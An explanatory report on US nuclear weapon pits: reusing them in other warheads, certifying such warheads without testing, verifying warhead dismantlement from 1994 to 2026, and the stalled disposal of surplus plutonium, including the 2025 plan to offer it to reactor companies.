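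If the pit needs changes, it may have to go to the plutonium building at Los Alamos. Kniss and Kornreich (2009) set out the steps in *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) on Pit Manufacturing Capacity*. Workers take the pit apart as far as necessary, reassemble and rejoin it with any new parts the design requires, and test the result without damaging it. Some minor changes would not need the plutonium building.

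Accepting the pit shows only that it is in good condition. Certification has to establish that the whole warhead will work.

### Certification without a nuclear test

The laboratories check their computer models of the new combination of pit, explosive and secondary against old test records and new experiments that produce no nuclear yield. In a hydrodynamic test, for example, they typically compress a substitute for the pit with real explosives and take X-rays as it collapses. Subcritical experiments use plutonium, but in an arrangement that cannot sustain a chain reaction.

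They use all this to estimate the ratio of margin to uncertainty, as in the National Academies' detonator example. Reusing a pit can reduce the margin and increase the uncertainty. Suppose, with invented figures, that a primary has a margin of 30 units and an uncertainty of 10, a ratio of 3. If the same pit, unchanged, gives a margin of 20 and an uncertainty of 16 in another warhead, the ratio falls to 1.25.

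The uncertainty grows because the old tests are less relevant. NNSA told Congress that a pit outside its original primary has "indirect ties to only a few nuclear tests". NNSA does not rely on the ratio alone. Experts still have to judge whether the models are reliable for designs so different from those the laboratories tested.

Moving the entire primary, including its explosives, is easier to justify than moving the pit alone, because it keeps a much stronger link to past tests. The B61-10 bomb, which entered the stockpile in 1990, comes closest to a completed example. The government made it from the warheads of Pershing II missiles withdrawn from Europe. Those warheads had been adapted from the B61, so their nuclear parts went back into a closely related weapon, and the pits had not spent years in storage on their own. NNSA warned in 2008 that only a limited number of primaries could accommodate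 modern safety and security features.

According to Spaulding, designers can recover lost margin by changing the explosive or adding more boost gas. They may also be able to modify the secondary to compensate for a weaker primary, which is practical because Y-12 can still make secondaries. NNSA noted that modifying the pit can help too.

These remedies have limits. Adding boost gas increases demand for tritium, and changing the explosive or secondary requires its own experiments. NNSA also found that adding safety improvements to an existing pit introduced new uncertainties and restricted how much margin designers could recover. A reused pit is therefore easiest to certify in a warhead with room to spare and modest safety requirements, nearly the opposite of a modern missile warhead with insensitive explosive.

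### How fast Los Alamos expected to reuse pits

Kniss and Kornreich, who worked on pit manufacturing at Los Alamos, wrote in November 2009 that the capacity to reuse pits with existing resources "always exceeds the capacity to produce new pits". They explained that the slowest and most difficult steps of manufacturing come in the middle of the process, when workers purify, cast and machine the plutonium. Reuse avoids most of that work, so the same equipment can handle more pits.

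In their forecasts, Los Alamos could, with suitable investment, reuse 40 pits a year by 2016, and 120 a year by 2018 if it installed a separate production line. Production of new pits would reach only 50 a year in 2020 and 80 in 2022.

But "always" overstates what the laboratory could do at the time. For 2010, Kniss and Kornreich gave the same range for both activities, 6 to 10 pits a year, and the reused pits would have met a development standard but not the stockpile standard. The two activities would also have competed for the same equipment until a separate line existed. The claim is convincing as a comparison of the work involved, but it is little help in estimating how soon anyone could have delivered the first 100 reused pits. NNSA had also not studied what the necessary equipment would cost.

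### Refurbish, reuse or replace

After the Reliable Replacement Warhead program failed, the Obama administration's Nuclear Posture Review of April 2010 set out three approaches to maintaining old warheads. Refurbishment keeps a warhead's own nuclear components or rebuilds them to the same design. Reuse takes nuclear components from a different warhead. Replacement uses newly made components based on designs that the United States has tested.

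The review strongly preferred refurbishment or reuse to replacement, but it did not rank the first two, although people often describe the three as a ranking. Reuse had been a way of coping without Rocky Flats and was now one of the government's two preferred methods. Replacement required specific authorisation from the president and approval from Congress.

The same review ruled out developing new US nuclear warheads. Life extensions would use only nuclear components based on tested designs, and would not support new military missions or provide new capabilities. A warhead assembled from the tested parts of two others could satisfy this rule.

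In 2012 the Nuclear Weapons Council, a joint committee of the defence and energy departments, adopted a plan to put old pits into other warheads on a large scale. Under the plan, which became known as "3+2", the United States would eventually have three warheads for ballistic missiles and two weapons for aircraft. The three missile warheads would be "interoperable", meaning that the Air Force and the Navy would use the same nuclear package in different outer shells. If one type failed, another could replace it on either service's missiles, so the country might need fewer spare warheads.

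The first interoperable warhead was to replace the Air Force's W78 and the Navy's W88. Planners expected it to use the same type of pit as the W87, another Air Force warhead. This pit is modern, fire-resistant and designed for insensitive explosive, but spares were limited. Spaulding counts 540 W87s, which the Air Force still needs. A large production run would therefore have required new pits as well as old ones. The government never publicly settled on pits for the second and third interoperable warheads, so nobody outside the government can say how many the whole plan would have taken from storage.

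The plan was expensive, and the Navy was unenthusiastic about replacing warheads it was already refurbishing. In 2014 the administration postponed the first interoperable warhead by five years. The warhead never reached production, and in 2018 the government chose the W87-1 instead, a warhead for the Air Force alone.

### Life extensions that kept the same type of pit

NNSA did refurbish large numbers of warheads while these plans were proposed and dropped. Refurbishment is easy to confuse with putting old pits into other warheads, because officials call both "reuse". A table note in a Defense Department handbook on nuclear weapons (2020) describes life extension programmes as ones that "reuse nuclear components", but the components need not come from another type of warhead. NNSA's *Warhead Modernization* (2024) defines a life extension as the refurbishment of warheads of one specific type.

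The W76-1, a submarine warhead that NNSA delivered from 2008 to 2019, fits this definition because it is a refurbished W76 with a W76 pit. The B61-12 bomb replaces three older versions, the B61-3, B61-4 and B61-7, and independent analysts generally trace its nuclear package to the B61-4. A particular bomb may not get its own old pit back, but its pit still comes from the B61 family.

Neither programme is a precedent for putting a W68 pit into a W89. NNSA told Congress in 2008 that life extensions up to then had made small changes to warheads for which it had plenty of relevant test data. Those life extensions show that the laboratories can certify a warhead with an old pit, but they are much weaker evidence that the same can be done with a pit in a different type of warhead.

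### Is a warhead made of old parts new?

The government argues that a warhead is not new if its nuclear parts are based on tested designs and it does the same job as before. The laboratories add that their changes stay within a range they understand from past tests, so they need no more nuclear explosions. On this view, an interoperable warhead would have been a life extension, even though it combined parts in a new way.

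Spaulding, writing for the Union of Concerned Scientists, counts the earth penetrator, the Reliable Replacement Warhead and the interoperable warheads as attempts to introduce new designs. Spaulding objects partly on political grounds, arguing that such projects show a persistent wish to improve US nuclear capabilities, at odds with the country's obligation to pursue disarmament under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Spaulding also recommends reusing old pits wherever feasible. These positions are compatible because reuse can avoid the cost and hazards of a pit factory even if the rest of the warhead is new.

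The government's own evidence favours the critics on the technical question. If a warhead made from old parts were not new, the laboratories could rely on the old tests, but NNSA told Congress that those tests bear only indirectly on a pit in a different primary. Kidder, who did not object to reuse, thought that a salvaged pit would make the W88 essentially a new design. The claim that such warheads are not new is most plausible when a whole primary goes into a closely related weapon, and least plausible for a weapon like the W89, with different cladding and explosive around the pit and a new missile to carry it.

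The refurbished W76-1 kept its old pit but apparently gained military value from a new fuze, the device that controls when a warhead explodes. NNSA maintained that the W76-1 was not a new warhead and provided no new military capabilities, as Physics Today's *Did a warhead's refurbishment enhance its military capabilities* reported. But according to an analysis in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the magazine cited, the fuze made the W76-1 precise enough to use against hardened targets. Previously, the W88 was the only submarine warhead that could do this reliably.

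Official language has since changed. In April 2024 the energy secretary and the head of NNSA told Congress that the W93, a planned submarine warhead, was "a new warhead program based on existing designs", The Washington Times (2024) reported. The two officials still cited the tested designs as a reason the W93 would need no nuclear test, but no longer as a reason to avoid calling it new.

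## Attempts to let outsiders check dismantlement, 1994 to today

Nearly everything outsiders know about dismantled US warheads comes from the US government, including NNSA's count and the federal safety board's reviews of pit storage. No foreign or international inspector confirms that Pantex has taken a warhead apart, or that a stored pit came out of one. *Nuclear Weapons: Monitoring Warhead Dismantlement* (Barth, 1999) told Congress that neither the United States nor Russia let foreign inspectors watch dismantlement, and that neither was likely to do so soon. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) reports that no country has yet tried to verify dismantlement under an arms control agreement with another.

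The arms control treaties did not require checks on warhead dismantlement. Fuller wrote in *Verification on the Road to Zero* that they dealt with warheads "only in the margins". They mostly limited missiles, bombers and launchers, which are large and fairly easy to count. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles made both sides destroy the missiles but let them keep the warheads, so the nuclear parts of the Pershing II could be reused in the B61-10 bomb. START I, signed in 1991, counted warheads by the missiles and bombers that carried them. New START (2010) capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads but did not cover warheads that were in storage, retired or meant for short-range weapons. A government could therefore comply by taking warheads off missiles and storing them.

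Several US agencies had tested stricter inspections in the 1960s, in a series of trials called Project Cloud Gap. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), inspectors had extensive access to Pantex and monitored the disassembly of pits at Rocky Flats. But this was an American exercise and did not lead to a treaty.

### The plan for mutual inspections, 1994 to 1995

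In March 1994 the US energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, and Russia's atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, announced that their countries intended to inspect each other's plutonium from dismantled weapons by the end of the year. Johnson and Gosnell, who both worked at US weapons laboratories, describe what followed in *Progress Toward Mutual Reciprocal Inspections of Fissile Materials from Dismantled Nuclear Weapons* (1995).

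A Russian delegation visited Rocky Flats in July, and an American one went to Seversk, a plutonium site in Siberia, in August. At each site the hosts measured the radiation from a few unopened containers of pits. The American instruments showed only that the gamma rays came from plutonium and that the neutron count exceeded what about 100 grams of it would produce. The Russians displayed the actual neutron count, which the Americans considered secret for their own pits.

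Both sides concluded that these measurements could not confirm that a container held a pit. A lump of scrap might have passed, and both countries had plutonium that had never been in a dismantled weapon. Russia was still making more, because the reactors that produced it also generated power. The Americans therefore proposed three measurements. The ratio of two plutonium isotopes would show whether the metal was weapons-grade, the neutron count would provide an estimate of its mass, and its shape would distinguish a pit from scrap.

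In November 1994, US and Russian scientists at Livermore tested measurement methods on plutonium that had not come from weapons. They measured the isotope ratio to within about 10 percent and the mass generally to within a factor of two, and considered that adequate, but they did not agree about shape.

They could not go on to measure real pits, because the results would have been classified and the governments had no agreement on exchanging such data. Negotiators were working on one, but Russian officials broke off the wider talks on transparency later in 1995, saying they had to review their policy. The planned inspections never began.

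Johnson and Gosnell noted that pits are easier for inspectors to track than highly enriched uranium from weapons. The uranium has other uses, so it is soon recast, and an inspector would have to follow it from one form to another. Both countries stored plutonium as whole pits, which keeps the pits available for reuse and also gives an inspector something recognisable to check.

### Helsinki and the study of Pantex, 1997

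Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed in Helsinki in March 1997 that a future treaty, START III, should cover warheads themselves. It would limit each side to between 2,000 and 2,500 strategic warheads by the end of 2007. It would also include measures for "the destruction of strategic nuclear warheads", partly to prevent a rapid increase in their number, according to the *Russia-United States Joint Statement on Parameters on Future Reduction in Nuclear Forces* (1997).

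However, the negotiations were to begin only when START II entered into force, and it never did. In November 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would reduce its strategic warheads without a formal agreement (Woolf 2001, *Arms Control and Strategic Nuclear Weapons*). President Putin wanted a treaty, and the two countries signed a short one in 2002 that limited deployed warheads but did not require either side to destroy any.

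The energy department had already studied how foreign inspectors could monitor dismantlement at Pantex. In *Transparency and Verification Options* (1997), the Department of Energy listed ten possible activities, from declarations to tracking the non-nuclear parts. A full inspection using them would go roughly like this:

1. The host country declares which warheads it will dismantle and when.
2. Inspectors first see the warhead while the military still has it, ideally as a crew takes it off a missile. They seal its container and record its radiation.
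3. At Pantex they check the seal in the Zone 4 storage area and follow the container to the gate of Zone 12, where the bays and cells are.
4. Inside Zone 12 they follow it to the door of the bay or cell, or check everything that enters and leaves a separate part of the zone. They search the bay before and after the work, so that nobody can hide a spare pit or leave the warhead behind.
5. The crew takes the warhead apart, usually out of the inspectors' sight.
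6. The inspectors compare the radiation from the pit's container with their earlier record, seal the container and follow it back to Zone 4. Cameras and later visits can confirm that it stays there.

The department compared four versions of this scheme. It rated how much confidence each would give both if inspectors learned only lower-level secrets, such as the dates of warhead movements, and if they could also see some classified nuclear weapons data.

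| What inspectors would monitor | Confidence without weapons data | Confidence with weapons data | Time to prepare | Cost of first inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage, and movements to and from the Zone 12 gate | Low | Moderate | 1 year | $2.5 million |
| The same, plus everything entering or leaving a separate dismantlement area | Moderate | High | 2 years | $12 million |
| Storage, and movements all the way to the bay or cell | Moderate | Moderate to high | 1.5 years | $6.5 million |
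| The dismantlement itself, in person or by camera | Moderate | High | 2 years | $6.5 million |

Secrecy was a much bigger obstacle than cost. Even the most expensive version, which needed another $5.5 million a year for resident inspectors, would have cost little compared with the $50 million that the department had reportedly just spent on the abandoned AT-400A container. The department thought that an X-ray could show whether a container held a warhead, but considered it too revealing even if the two countries agreed to exchange classified data. It instead proposed tracking the warhead from military custody and comparing radiation signatures. Barth reports that tests on real US weapons in late 1997 and early 1999 could distinguish warhead types and match warheads to their dismantled components.

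The department also worried about the warheads it would keep. If it dismantled half the W76s under inspection, anything the Russians learned would apply to the other half, which would still be on submarines. Pantex also maintained those weapons, and the department suggested moving inspected dismantlement to a separate building in Nevada.

The study did not cover what eventually happened to the pits. A treaty like this would have verified that pits went into storage, but would not by itself have kept them there.

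### The Trilateral Initiative, 1996 to 2002

In September 1996 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) launched the Trilateral Initiative, which dealt with the material after dismantlement. It was meant to produce inspections for material that a country had permanently given up using in weapons but that was still in classified forms, including pits and even whole warheads. The IAEA normally checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The United States had placed two tons of plutonium under IAEA inspection in 1993, but it could withdraw the plutonium at will, and the agency's usual measurements would have revealed secrets if used on a pit.

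Thomas Shea ran the IAEA's office for the initiative throughout. He writes in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the parties considered having inspectors confirm that an object was a particular warhead or component, or track warheads from the time they left their missiles, but decided that this would raise too many security concerns. Instead, the IAEA would accept classified objects without trying to establish that they were weapon parts. To decide how many containers to check, the parties assumed that losing about 1 percent of the monitored stock could matter strategically. For a stock of 12,000 pits, that would be about 120.

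Kane, Lemley and colleagues describe two ways inspectors can use radiation measurements. The attribute method checks an object against a list of agreed properties. The template method compares it with a reference object, such as a warhead taken from a randomly chosen missile, and requires inspectors to store secret data from that reference. The Trilateral Initiative used three attributes: the object contains plutonium, its ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1, and its plutonium mass exceeds an agreed threshold.

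Both methods need an information barrier, a shielded system that makes the secret measurement but shows the inspector only a pass or a fail. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes a design whose computers have no hard drives and hold secret data only in memory that needs power. If anyone opens the system during a secret measurement, a separate device cuts the power and the data disappear. The system also has an open mode for unclassified test objects, in which inspectors can see the full results. The mode switches have no data connection to the measuring equipment, so the equipment should behave the same way in both modes.

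Russian scientists at Sarov built this instrument and demonstrated it to Americans in June 2009, seven years after the initiative ended. *AVNG System Demonstration*, by Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, gives thresholds of 2 kilograms for the mass and 0.1 for the isotope ratio. One test object contained 3.5 kilograms of plutonium, of which 6.6 percent was plutonium-240 and 91.5 percent plutonium-239, a ratio of about 0.07.

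The instrument calculates the mass from two measurements. In simplified terms, the neutron count gives the amount of plutonium-240, here about 231 grams, and the gamma rays give the fraction of the metal that is plutonium-240, here 0.066. Dividing the first by the second gives 3.5 kilograms. The object passed all three tests, and the panel showed three green lights. In secure mode, an inspector would have seen the lights but not the mass or the isotope ratio of 0.07.

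A 1-kilogram object made of the same plutonium failed only the mass test. Another 1-kilogram object, with an isotope ratio of 0.25, failed both the mass and isotope tests. The Russians also measured a decoy that gave off neutrons and gamma rays but contained no plutonium, and the instrument again gave the correct result. They had made a 2-kilogram object with a ratio of 0.10, exactly on both thresholds, which would have been the hardest test, but Kondratov and colleagues do not list it among the measurements.

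The choice of 0.1 was partly diplomatic. The United States publishes its definition of weapons-grade plutonium, but Russia kept the composition of its own secret. *Attributes and Thresholds in Measurements for Transparency Initiatives* (Johnson 2000) explains that scientists picked a number that did not reveal it. The number also left room for measurement error. A 10 percent error would raise the ratio for weapons plutonium from 0.07 to at most 0.077, and lower the ratio for typical reactor plutonium from 0.25 to no less than 0.225.

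### A real pit at Los Alamos, August 2000

On 16 August 2000 Russian officials at Los Alamos watched an American version of the system measure an actual pit. *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration* describes six attributes. Three were the same as in the Trilateral Initiative, but the mass threshold was only 500 grams. The other three were that the plutonium was not oxide, that it was roughly symmetrical and that it dated from before 1997. The date mattered because the two countries had agreed to keep plutonium produced since then out of weapons.

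The Americans first measured two unclassified plutonium samples with the results in full view, then switched to secure mode for the pit. The Russians then chose one of the samples to be measured again in secure mode, to check that the system gave the same answers. The Americans showed, without releasing classified information, that the pit had the declared characteristics.

Many of the Trilateral Initiative's experts also took part in the demonstration, which was a separate effort. It showed that an information barrier could work on a real pit, but it did not settle whether an inspector should trust a machine built and operated by the host. Langner and colleagues wrote that the American prototypes had developed intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode, when nobody could see the diagnostic data. An inspector could not easily have told such a fault from cheating.

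By November 2001 the United States and Russia had nearly agreed on a model contract for inspections, which would begin at storage sites at Mayak in Russia and Savannah River in South Carolina. Shea blames the new Bush and Putin administrations for halting the work, and says a separate agreement on disposing of surplus plutonium had already drawn attention away from it. In 2002 the parties declared the initiative a success and closed it. Neither country later submitted pits for inspection.

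In its final report, the working group said it had found no technical problem that would prevent such inspections. That was optimistic, because in late 2001 the parties had still not set the mass threshold and no instrument existed for use in the field. Engineers could work on these problems, but the governments gave up before they were solved. Shea and Rockwood have since argued that the model agreement could still be the basis for new ones.

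### What a green light proves

As Johnson described it, the attribute method accepts an object as what it is declared to be if it has all the expected properties. Passing the three Trilateral tests shows that a container holds more than the threshold amount of plutonium with a suitable isotope ratio, so a plain block of weapons-grade metal would also pass. The three extra tests at Los Alamos made such a substitution harder, but a country could still pass them by casting a symmetrical piece of old plutonium that had never been in a warhead.

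Even if the object is a pit, the measurement cannot show which warhead it came from or that the warhead no longer exists. Establishing either depends on the seals and tracking, and Barth notes that some scientists thought most seals were not fully tamper-proof.

Measurements cannot reveal pits that a country does not present. If a government declared 1,000 pits but had 1,200, inspectors could measure all 1,000, find every one genuine, and have no hint of the other 200. To look for those, they would need production records, intelligence or the right to inspect undeclared sites. Measuring a pit also does not make it any less usable in a weapon.

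### Disabling pits where they are

Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, addressed that last problem in his 1998 paper *Pit-Stuffing*. Boost gas enters the hollow pit through a narrow tube, and Bunn proposed pushing steel wire through the tube until it filled the cavity. The explosives could then no longer compress the pit enough for a nuclear explosion. Los Alamos had developed the technique to make unsafe warheads harmless. Bunn wrote that stuffing one pit took one person a minute or two, not counting the safety procedures for handling a live warhead.

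Foreign inspectors would leave after watching the host's technicians insert the wire. The host would then dismantle the warheads in private, at its own pace. When the inspectors returned, they would take a gamma-ray image of a small patch of each pit, perhaps one square inch, and look for the wire. They would never need to enter the dismantlement area. Technicians could also insert wire into the thousands of pits already in storage.

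Bunn acknowledged that experts still had to establish whether someone could pull the wire back out and whether stuffed pits would be safe to store for decades. He suggested fraying the end of the wire so that it would catch inside the pit. A country could also cut the pit open, remove the wire and remanufacture the pit.

Stuffing would therefore prevent pit reuse but not pit recycling. The United States, which could barely make pits, would have lost the use of its stuffed pits for many years, while a country with a working production line would have lost much less. This may help to explain why Washington did not take up the idea, since it was planning new uses for old pits at the time. The objection does not apply to pits that the government had already declared surplus. In a later chapter, *Transparent and Irreversible Dismantlement*, Bunn argued that governments could begin permanently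 disabling thousands of weapons within months of deciding to.

### Research and exercises, 2019 to 2026

Recent research has focused on proving that an object is genuine while revealing as little as possible about it. In cryptography, a zero-knowledge proof lets one party show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Kowitt and colleagues, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, apply a similar idea to physical objects.

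A beam of neutrons passes through the object. Each isotope absorbs neutrons of particular energies, and slower neutrons reach the detector later, so the instrument can pick out an isotope by counting only at certain times. The host places a foil of secret thickness in the beam, and the inspector measures a reference object and then the candidate with the same foil in place. If the two objects are identical, the counts should match, but the foil alters both results, so the inspector can't work out what is in either object.

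In their test, highly enriched uranium represented the genuine item and depleted uranium a fake. The instrument compared the count at an energy that uranium-235 absorbs with the count at one it does not. The ratio was 0.372 for the genuine item and 0.482 for the fake, a difference of six times the measurement uncertainty.

The electronics are deliberately old-fashioned, with about 500 ordinary parts large enough to X-ray or test one by one. Only 15 of them handle the raw signal. Hidden functions are much easier to rule out in this design than in a modern chip with millions of transistors. The inspectors could also bring several copies of the equipment and let the host take all but two apart. If two out of ten copies were rigged, the chance that those two would be the ones left intact is 1 in 45.

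Kowitt and colleagues had no plutonium for the experiment. They expect the method to work on plutonium with different timing, but they have not shown this. They also have not yet tested the method against a fake with the right material in the wrong shape.

In *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025), Perry and Zhukov propose a "passport" for every warhead, which would make a country's declarations harder to alter later. Each time a warhead moved or changed status, its owner would send the other country an encoded record and a zero-knowledge proof that the change obeyed the treaty. The other country could later ask to see selected records, and the owner could not have altered them in the meantime. But the proofs cover only what the owner enters, so a warhead left out from the beginning would have no passport to check. Countries do need accurate inventories for their own security,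 as Perry and Zhukov argue, but they could still send a rival an incomplete one.

Diplomats and technical experts have also practised inspections. A partnership of about 25 countries, led by the US State Department and a private foundation, ran mock dismantlement exercises in 2019 and 2022, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Exercises Build Foundation for Trust and Expertise*. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation later brought together 25 diplomats, officers and officials for three days to practise negotiating verification, according to its *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026). Such exercises can expose flaws in a procedure and train people to use it, but they don't test it on participants with real warheads to hide.

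Politics have become less favourable to outside checks. The Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (2026) reported that New START expired in February 2026 and that the conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty failed that spring. The association also cited SIPRI's estimate that the world's total number of warheads "likely declined" in 2025 through retirement and dismantlement, while active stockpiles grew. The decline is an estimate because no inspector has counted the dismantled warheads.

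## Surplus plutonium and the disposal that stalled, 1995 to today

Inspectors could at best have confirmed that pits were in storage. To give up the pits permanently, the United States had to convert the plutonium into a form that nobody could readily use in a weapon. It declared more than 50 metric tons surplus in the mid-1990s and later promised Russia it would dispose of 34 tons. Since then it has dropped three disposal methods, one after another.

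### What a surplus declaration binds the government to

In March 1995 President Clinton announced that the United States would withdraw 200 tons of plutonium and highly enriched uranium from its weapons stockpile and never again use it to build weapons. NNSA's *Draft Environmental Impact Statement for the Surplus Plutonium Disposition Program* (2022) dates the decision on the plutonium to 1994. NNSA defines surplus plutonium as plutonium that has no identified use in a government programme and is not in any of the national security reserves.

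This definition depends on the government's plans, not on any property of the metal, so a surplus pit at Pantex differs from a reserve pit only in how the inventory lists it. A later president could reverse the declaration, but the government also made two firmer commitments. One was the agreement with Russia, which Russia has since left. The other is to South Carolina, where the Department of Energy had brought plutonium to make reactor fuel. The department gave up the fuel plant and, in a 2020 settlement with the state, promised to remove 9.5 tons of plutonium by 2037. That promise is still in force, but it covers the plutonium's location, not its form. The department could apparently keep the promise without burying the plutonium, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials (2025), a group of independent experts.

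### Which tonnage is which

Published figures for the surplus differ mainly because they count different things.

| Metric tons | What the figure covers |
|---|---|
| 61.5 | Everything the United States has declared surplus: 52.5 in 1994 and 9 in 2007 |
| 38.2 | The weapons-grade part of the first declaration |
| About 57 | The surplus still in the department's inventory in 2019 |
| 34 | The minimum that the United States and Russia each agreed to dispose of |
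| 33.3 | Surplus plutonium in the form of pits in 2019 |
| 40 | What the United States planned to dilute and bury: apparently the 34 tons plus 6 more |
| 19.7 | What the department is offering to reactor companies |

Of the 52.5 tons of surplus plutonium, 38.2 were weapons-grade, and the other 14.3 contained too much plutonium-240 to qualify. NNSA sets the limit at 7 percent plutonium-240. The agreement with Russia set it at about 9 percent, using the same 0.1 ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 as the Trilateral Initiative. The 9 tons added in 2007 brought the weapons-grade surplus to about 47 tons. Clarke (2026), in *U.S. Selects Companies for Controversial Plutonium Transfer*, puts it at more than 50 tons, which probably includes some lower-grade plutonium.

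GAO's *Surplus Plutonium Disposition* (2019) lists 43.8 tons of metal that the Department of Energy could convert to oxide. It puts this at 77 percent of the surplus, which implies a total of about 57 tons. The other 4 or 5 tons of the original 61.5 had presumably been buried as waste, much of it scrap from places like Rocky Flats.

The 34 tons in the agreement included plutonium that was never in a pit, so its closeness to the 33.3 tons in pits is a coincidence. Moniak's national inventory averages 3.3 kilograms of plutonium per pit. At that average, the government had about 10,000 surplus pits, although some were probably still inside retired warheads.

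### From a pit to fuel or waste

In *Management and Disposition of Excess Weapons Plutonium* (1994), the National Academy of Sciences proposed a "spent fuel standard" for disposal, under which weapons plutonium should become roughly as hard to obtain and use in a bomb as the plutonium in ordinary spent fuel from power reactors. The world already had far more plutonium in spent fuel than in surplus weapons, so the academy saw little point in exceeding this standard. Until the plutonium met it, the academy wanted governments to guard the material as strictly as complete weapons.

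Workers first have to take the pit apart. At Los Alamos, they cut it open in a glovebox, a sealed cabinet with gloves built into the walls, and separate the plutonium from the other materials. The pit can then no longer be reused intact, but its plutonium can still be recycled into a new pit.

They then heat the metal in oxygen to turn it into plutonium oxide powder. The powder no longer has the pit's secret shape, which makes inspection easier, but it is still good weapons material. The International Atomic Energy Agency estimates that a country could turn plutonium metal into finished weapon parts in 7 to 10 days, oxide in one to three weeks, and the plutonium in spent fuel in one to three months. These times assume that the country has every facility ready and needs only enough for one weapon. Even so, they suggest that oxide is much closer to a pit than to spent fuel in how quickly it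 could be made into weapon parts.

One disposal route is to blend the plutonium oxide with uranium oxide to make mixed-oxide fuel. Fresh fuel is only a little harder to use in a weapon than pure plutonium oxide, because chemists can separate the two metals. After a year or more in a reactor, the fuel is so radioactive that separating out the plutonium requires a heavily shielded plant with remote controls. The reactor also splits some of the plutonium and raises the share of plutonium-240 in the rest. This change in isotopes is the weakest of these barriers to weapons use, since the United States successfully tested a weapon made with reactor-grade plutonium in 1962.

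Workers can instead dilute the oxide by blending it with another powder in a can. They put the can in a bag and then a second can, and load it into a drum. The drum goes to the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP), a repository in a salt bed about 650 metres below the New Mexico desert. The added powder makes the plutonium bulkier and harder to purify. But it does not change the isotopes or emit the kind of radiation that protects spent fuel, so the diluted oxide falls short of the academy's standard until it is underground. Thieves would find it very hard to reach the drums there, but the government that runs the repository could reopen it, though the work would be slow and visible.

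### The agreement with Russia and the South Carolina fuel plant

The energy department decided in 1997 to make some of the plutonium into reactor fuel and immobilise the rest by locking it into ceramic and surrounding it with glass containing highly radioactive waste. In January 2000 it chose the Savannah River Site for the three plants it needed: one to take pits apart and convert the metal, one to make fuel and one to immobilise plutonium.

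Later that year the United States and Russia signed the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement, which required each to dispose of at least 34 tons of weapons-grade plutonium. Any method not named in the agreement needed the written consent of both countries. This clause gave Russia grounds to object when the United States later changed its plans.

The United States cancelled the immobilisation plant in 2002 and decided the next year to turn all 34 tons into fuel. Russia wanted to burn its share in fast reactors, which can also be run to produce more plutonium than they consume. An amendment signed in 2010 allowed this, provided the reactors consumed more plutonium than they produced during the disposal. The amended agreement took effect in July 2011.

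Construction of the American fuel plant began in 2007, and the plant's cost rose greatly. In 2016 the Obama administration proposed abandoning it. Energy Secretary Rick Perry halted construction in May 2018, when the plant was about 70 percent complete, and NNSA ended the contract that October. The Energy Department estimated that making the fuel would cost another $49 billion, compared with $20 billion to dilute and bury the plutonium. The government had already spent about $7 billion, according to a campaigners' statement in nuclear-news' *Public Interest Groups Warn National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) on Plutonium Giveaway* (2026). NNSA is now converting the unfinished building into a factory for new pits.

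Almost no American weapons plutonium went through a reactor in this period. The exception was a trial in which the department sent about 140 kilograms to France, where a plant made it into four fuel assemblies. A power station in South Carolina began using them in 2005.

### Russia's objection to dilution

President Putin complained in April 2016 that the United States could retrieve the buried plutonium and use it in weapons again. On 3 October he suspended the agreement. He also made demands unrelated to plutonium, including an end to American sanctions and a smaller NATO presence in eastern Europe, so dilution was at most one of his reasons. The United States did not accept the suspension as valid, and in 2022 NNSA still called it "purported". Putin signed a law withdrawing from the agreement on 27 October 2025.

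Putin was right that dilution is reversible, and the diluted plutonium remains weapons-grade. It is less clear why the United States would dig it up. A government that needed plutonium quickly would start with the thousands of pits at Pantex, and would have to use a great many of them before reopening a salt mine became worthwhile. Plutonium can also be recovered from spent fuel, especially by a country that has chemical separation plants. Turning the American plutonium into reactor fuel would have put it behind a stronger barrier, but in 2016 the surplus pits were a much bigger reserve for new weapons than the plutonium at WIPP.

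Dilution was also slow. NNSA approved it in 2016 for 6 tons of plutonium that had not come from pits, and in 2020 for another 7.1 tons. The first shipment of the 6 tons reached WIPP in December 2022, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials.

Pits were harder to dispose of because they had to be taken apart first, and the plant meant to do this was never built. Los Alamos could do the work only on a small scale, in the same building where it was trying to restart pit production. NNSA (2024) announced that it would delay its new pit disassembly project by about ten years, but said it remained "fully committed" to disposing of all 34 tons. Disposal of the surplus pits had therefore largely stalled a year before President Trump cancelled the programme.

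### Offering the plutonium to reactor companies

Trump's order of 23 May 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Reinvigorating the Nuclear Industrial Base* (2025), halted dilution except where the government's obligations to South Carolina required it. It directed the energy secretary to process the surplus and offer it to industry for reactor fuel instead. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026), Congress provided $10 million for the dilution programme's construction projects in fiscal 2026, and NNSA requested none for 2027.

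The Department of Energy (2026) names five companies selected under the new programme for negotiations over nearly 20 tons of plutonium: Exodys Energy, Flibe Energy, Oklo, SHINE Technologies and Standard Nuclear. The talks began on 27 May 2026 and were still going on in late June. The companies would pay to design, build, run and eventually dismantle any plant that processed the plutonium, and would have to submit plans for guarding it. Energy Secretary Chris Wright once sat on Oklo's board but sold his shares before taking office, according to Clarke.

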